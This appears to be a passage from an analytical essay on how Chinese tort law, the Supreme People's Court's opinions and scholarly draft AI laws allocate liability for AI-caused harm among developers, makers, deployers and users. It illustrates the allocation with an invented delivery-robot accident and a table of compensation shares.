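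Victims of defamation or invasions of privacy have another way to avoid this problem. Under Article 7, they can notify the provider of a generative AI service that its system's output infringes their personality rights. The notice must include initial evidence and the victim's identity. If the provider does not promptly stop the output, it is liable for the resulting harm. The victim needs to prove only the notice and the provider's failure to act promptly, and nobody has to explain how the model works. But this does little about harm that occurred before the notice, and it would not help the farmer, whose loss does not concern personality rights.

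If the developer hands over every file but the logs do not show why the controller made its mistake, the court has no basis for an adverse inference, because the developer has withheld nothing. If the rest of the evidence is inconclusive, the farmer loses, because the farmer still bears the burden of proof.

### Reversing the burden or disclosing the evidence

Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2020) propose moving the burden of proof on design defects to the defendant. They wrote before the Civil Code took effect, but their proposals are still relevant because the Code kept the basic rule on producers. Under their rule, the farmer would win even if the evidence about the controller's design were inconclusive, as long as the damage and the causal link were clear.

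The reversal need not make a developer liable for every accident, even if nobody fully understands the system. A developer could offer evidence of safety without explaining each decision, by showing how often the controller fails, how that compares with alternative designs, and what safeguards it built in. It is also much better placed than the farmer to test the controller.

Ning and Li would also make designers liable without fault, because designing an AI system is complex and a company other than the manufacturer may do it. If a software firm designed the model and another company built the controller, the farmer could sue the software firm directly without showing that it counted as a producer. This would be especially useful if the manufacturer were insolvent. Their third proposal, to add ethical norms to the test for a defect, is less convincing. They want to prevent AI from "intentionally"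 harming people, but judges would need to know which norms apply, and a system that endangers people is usually defective under the existing test.

Hong Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, rejects both expanding product liability and granting AI legal personality. Wu distinguishes legal risk from mere danger and argues that calling an AI activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify no-fault liability. In Wu's view, fault liability should remain the general rule because it lets courts examine what each party did and can accommodate many kinds of claim. Wu would add duties of transparency and disclosure of evidence to deal with opacity.

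Disclosure can help prove fault even when the AI model is opaque. Fault concerns people's conduct, and companies usually keep ordinary records of that. Test plans could show that nobody had tried the controller with a faulty sensor, and emails could show that a manager had ignored complaints from other farms. A judge can understand this evidence without knowing how the model works.

But disclosure can only give the victim evidence that exists. If the developer was careful and the cause remains unknown, the farmer bears the loss under Wu's approach, while under Ning and Li's the developer bears it unless it can show the design was sound. Ning and Li's rule seems better for controllers and other physical products, because the developer can test the design and spread the cost of accidents through its prices. Wu's approach suits chatbots better, because a false answer is often harmless and it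 is unclear what a chatbot without defects would be.

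## How is responsibility shared among developers, deployers and users?

Chen is not known to have said how compensation should be divided among developers, deployers and users. The abstract of his 2018 article is about the legal status of the robot itself. The title of his 2026 article, *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?*, places it in the debate about AI legislation but does not show his views on liability. In June 2026, scholars and company lawyers met at Tongji University to discuss legislation for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Chen is not among the speakers and moderators named in Fudan University's *AI Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026). The answer therefore has to come from the Civil Code, the SPC opinions and draft laws by other scholars.

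### A worked example

The following accident is invented. A delivery robot runs into a pedestrian at night and breaks the pedestrian's leg, causing a loss of 200,000 yuan. Three companies contributed:

- The developer trained the robot's vision model on too few images of people in dark clothing.
- The maker left out a bumper sensor that would have stopped the robot on contact.
- The operating company, which is the deployer, kept sending the robot out after dark although its staff had reported near misses.

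Suppose a court would put their contributions at 30, 50 and 20 per cent.

If the robot was defective, the pedestrian does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Under Article 1203 the pedestrian can claim from the maker or from the dealer that sold the robot, and if the defect counts as the cause of the whole injury, either owes the full 200,000 yuan. A dealer that pays can recover the amount from the maker, because the defect arose in production. If the dealer had caused the defect, for instance by disconnecting a sensor, a maker that paid could recover the amount from the dealer.

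The operating company neither made nor sold the robot, so the pedestrian would have to prove that the company was at fault. The maker could also cite the company's carelessness to argue for paying less. When a defect in a car with driver assistance combines with the driver's fault, the SPC opinions apply Article 1172, which divides liability into shares. If a court treated the robot the same way, the maker would owe 160,000 yuan for the defect and the operating company 40,000.

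The developer supplied only the model, so a court might not regard it as the robot's producer. The maker may still be able to pass on part of the loss to the developer. Article 1204 allows recourse against third parties whose fault made a product defective. It names carriers and warehouses, but its wording could also cover a software supplier. The maker would then recover 60,000 of its 160,000 yuan if it could prove the developer's fault and had not waived the claim in their contract.

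If the pedestrian cannot prove a defect, the claim depends on fault. The companies acted separately, so Article 1171 makes all three jointly and severally liable if each one's carelessness was enough to cause the whole injury. The pedestrian could collect 200,000 yuan from the operating company alone, which could then recover 60,000 from the developer and 100,000 from the maker.

These facts do not fit Article 1171 well, because the missing sensor would have caused no harm if the model had recognised the pedestrian. Article 1172 is more likely to apply, and each company would owe only its own share. If the court cannot work out the shares, each company owes a third. That would raise the operating company's bill by two-thirds and cut the maker's by a third, so a maker may benefit if nobody can explain its system.

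Now suppose the pedestrian was looking at a phone and stepped into the robot's path. If the court applies Article 1173 and assigns the pedestrian 20 per cent of the responsibility, the total falls to 160,000 yuan, and the court divides that amount among the companies.

| Situation | Who owes what (yuan) | If the pedestrian was 20 per cent at fault | What a faultless pedestrian receives if the operating company cannot pay |
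|---|---|---|---|
| A defect caused the whole injury (Article 1203) | Maker or dealer: 200,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| Each company's carelessness was enough (Article 1171) | Any of the three: 200,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| Partial causes, known shares (Article 1172) | Developer 60,000; maker 100,000; operating company 40,000 | 48,000; 80,000; 32,000 | 160,000 |
| Partial causes, unknown shares (Article 1172) | About 66,700 each | About 53,300 each | About 133,300 |

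The last column matters most to the pedestrian, who had no say in which companies worked together.

### The SPC opinions on particular actors

The SPC opinions contain no general formula for dividing liability, but several provisions deal with particular actors. Liu Yan quotes Judge Li Jian as saying that, in copyright disputes over AI-generated content, each party's liability should match its control and duty of care. Courts consider the technology and business model, what each party did to produce the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions the parties took and who profited. A user infringes copyright by generating something substantially similar to an earlier work that the user knew or should have known about, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

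Control is a sensible guide to who could have prevented an accident, but a court should ask what each company controlled when it made its mistake. Looking only at control at the time of the accident can be misleading. In the robot case, the maker could have fitted the sensor, and the operating company could have kept the robot indoors at night. The developer may have had no access to the robot by the time of the collision, but its choice of training data months earlier helped cause it.

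For chatbots, Article 7 of the SPC opinions makes users liable if they maliciously enter prompts that lead the system to produce infringing content and someone suffers harm. The provider's duty to act on a notice also applies, and includes blocking the prompts. The opinions refer to Article 1195 of the Civil Code, under which a provider that fails to act on a valid notice is jointly and severally liable with the user for the additional harm. For example, if a user maliciously prompts a chatbot to generate a false criminal accusation against a neighbour, the user is liable for all the resulting harm. If the provider fails to act on a valid notice, it shares liability for the harm that occurs after it should have acted.

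Cheng Zijiao (2026), in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* ("The SPC Draws Red Lines for AI"), quotes Zhou Jiahai, who heads the research office of the Supreme People's Court (SPC). Like the Hangzhou court, Zhou accepts that a provider can't foresee everything its system generates, but points out that it can act once someone has told it about a problem. This reasoning justifies leniency towards individual answers, but it is less convincing where the same failure recurs, because a provider can test for a known pattern without waiting for a victim to complain.

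Developers of free open-source software receive special protection. *人民法院报* (2026), in *以人为本智能向善* ("People-Centred, AI for Good"), reports that courts should consider the type of licence, restrictions on use, safety measures and disclosure of information. A court may find a developer not liable if the developer provided a code module free as open source and publicly explained its functions and security risks. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing justifies the exemption on the grounds that such developers earn nothing from the software and cannot control what others do with it.

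If the vision model were free and open-source, this rule might protect its developer. But the rule is in the intellectual property part of the opinions, and it does not obviously cover an injury like the pedestrian's broken leg. If it does, the maker of a defective robot would still owe the pedestrian compensation but would lose its recourse against the developer. That seems fair where the maker chose the module and could have tested it. Fang thinks the limits of the exemptions for open-source and closed-source models still need to be made more workable.

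Jiang reports that the court's adjudication committee wanted judges to restrain the profit motive of developers and providers and induce them to take more responsibility for safety, even with these protections in place.

### Automated and assisted driving

The most specific rules on sharing liability concern cars. An Ranran (2026), in *读懂最高法新规* ("Understanding the SPC's New Rules"), explains them using a commentary by Zhou Jiahai and other drafters. Until legislators write special rules for automated cars, courts must apply the existing law on traffic accidents and product liability. They first decide each party's share of liability for the accident, as they would with ordinary cars. They then look at the cause to decide who on each side should ultimately pay.

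With driver assistance, a human must keep watching the road. If a defect in the car and the driver's fault together cause the harm, the victim can sue the driver and the producer or seller in the same case, and Article 1172 determines the shares. For example, if a driver was watching a film when the assistance system failed to brake, and the court puts the driver's share of a 200,000-yuan loss at 60 per cent, the driver owes 120,000 yuan and the producer owes 80,000.

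The drafters say this helps victims obtain full and timely compensation, especially when the driver has no money and the insurance is insufficient. It does help compared with suing the driver alone. But if the driver and the insurer can pay only 50,000 yuan between them, the victim receives 130,000 and bears the other 70,000. Joint and several liability would make the producer pay that 70,000.

The opinions contain no matching rule on how to share responsibility for fully automated driving. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told An that this is mainly because such a car has no driver. Zhang does not rule out a duty for a person inside to supervise the car, but notes that hardly any automated cars are on the road outside tests and demonstrations. For now, it is unclear what liability a passenger could face for ignoring a warning.

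Evidence is often the main obstacle. Liu Xi (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！* ("'Passing the Buck in an Emergency' Is History"), describes a common complaint that the assistance system switches off a second before the crash and hands control back to the driver. Under the opinions, courts can require producers, sellers and operators to supply, as far as the case requires, true and complete records of driving events. The records may show when the system gave its warning and whether the driver had time to react. A late warning does not excuse a driver who had stopped watching long before, but it may increase the producer's share of responsibility.

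Two other developments will affect who pays. A mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems takes effect on 1 January 2027, which should make it easier for victims to prove that a car is defective if it fails to meet the standard. In August 2026, the national legislature began reviewing a draft of the Road Traffic Safety Law. Under the draft, the producer or importer, rather than the person inside, would be responsible for traffic violations committed while automated driving was active. Cars that offer only assistance would be treated as ordinary cars. The rule on violations concerns penalties, so it would not by itself decide who compensates an injured pedestrian.

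Criminal courts already hold the person using driver assistance responsible for the driving. An describes a case in which a drunk man used a device to evade the system's safety monitoring and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. The court sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan. In a civil case, a user who did this would presumably bear a large share of the liability, though a producer whose monitoring was easy to defeat might still owe something.

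The driving rules apply to cars, so a court would probably use them for a small delivery robot only by analogy. Yonnex Li (2026) reports in *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* that in June 2026 Wang Jiangqiao of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court set out "layered liability" for harm caused by AI-powered robots. The term suggests that different companies are liable for different parts of the system, but it could mean either that each company owes a separate share or that victims must claim against the companies in a set order. A judge's outline cannot replace Articles 1171 and 1172, so it does not change the figures in the example.

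### Should a statute fix the shares?

A statute could set fixed shares of liability, such as 30 per cent for the developer, 50 for the maker and 20 for the operating company. Everyone would know the figures in advance and could insure accordingly. But an operating company that had ignored ten near misses would owe the same share as one that had inspected the robot every morning. The two best-known scholarly drafts mainly specify who must prove fault and when one company must pay for another, and neither sets percentages.

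A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the earlier draft, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Under its Article 66, developers and providers that fail to fulfil their obligations under the law are liable for the resulting harm unless they prove that they were not at fault. This presumes fault for AI in general, which goes far beyond the Civil Code. The article leaves unclear who must prove the breach of an obligation and has no rule for dividing the loss. Article 7 only makes those who develop, provide or use AI responsible for their own activities, so courts would still need Articles 1171 and 1172 of the Code.

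The 2024 draft by Zhang and colleagues presumes fault only for providers of "critical AI". This category includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size or scale of use. Providers of other AI are liable if they failed to meet their obligations under the law, and users are liable if they were at fault.

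The draft covers the relations between companies in more detail than the model law does. If a user commits a tort with an AI service and the provider does not act promptly on a notice, the provider is jointly and severally liable for the additional harm. A provider that knew or should have known about the tort and did nothing is jointly and severally liable with the user. Providers and users that have compensated a victim for a defective product can seek reimbursement from its producer and seller. The victim can also claim from the provider's or user's insurer, and the wrongdoer pays whatever the insurance does not cover.

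Either draft is difficult to apply to the delivery robot. The operating company could be a provider, because it offers a delivery service to the public, or a user, because another company made the robot. Under the 2024 draft, the company must prove that it was not at fault if it is a provider of critical AI, but the pedestrian must prove the company's fault if it is a user. The recourse rule also does not say how much a careless operating company can recover. A court would have to deduct the company's own share, or the maker would pay for the near misses that the company ignored.

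Fudan University reports that Long Weiqiu of Beihang University, speaking at the Tongji symposium, called for a clearer boundary between the liability of agents and that of large models. The 2024 draft places liability for unlawful and harmful uses of a foundation model mainly on those who build, provide or use the AI derived from it. The foundation model's provider is jointly and severally liable only if it knew or should have known of illegal activities and failed to act, and the rule exempts open-source models. This rule works when a customer uses a model for fraud, but it gives little guidance when a law-abiding manufacturer puts a model into a robot and the model fails to recognise people in the dark.

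Xu Rongling objects to making liability depend on categories such as "critical AI". The approach comes from the European Union, which regulates AI by level of risk. Lawmakers and scholars have applied it to tort law by adjusting the test for causation to the system's risk level or by imposing strict liability for high-risk AI. Xu argues that this confuses two branches of law. Administrative law protects the public interest and can set safety duties before anyone is hurt, while tort law should distinguish cases by the right or interest that the victim has lost. In Xu's view, giving the technology's risk level priority over that distinction leaves everyone's liability uncertain.

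Two delivery robots might each break a pedestrian's leg, one with a model just large enough to count as critical and the other with a slightly smaller model. Only the pedestrian injured by the first robot would benefit from presumed fault, although the size of the model has nothing to do with the injury.

But Chinese tort law already takes risk into account, since the Civil Code imposes no-fault liability for highly dangerous activities. Xu also acknowledges that ordinary tort claims handle some AI risks poorly, and would allow a general provision to cover new risks where necessary. The stronger part of the objection is therefore that regulators' categories serve a different purpose and should not automatically decide private claims.

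A statute could avoid this problem by presuming that, when an AI system in a physical product causes bodily injury, each company that supplied or ran the system was at fault. Companies that failed to rebut the presumption would be jointly and severally liable, so the pedestrian could recover the whole 200,000 yuan from any of them that could pay. The companies, which have the logs and the contracts, would then argue among themselves about their shares.
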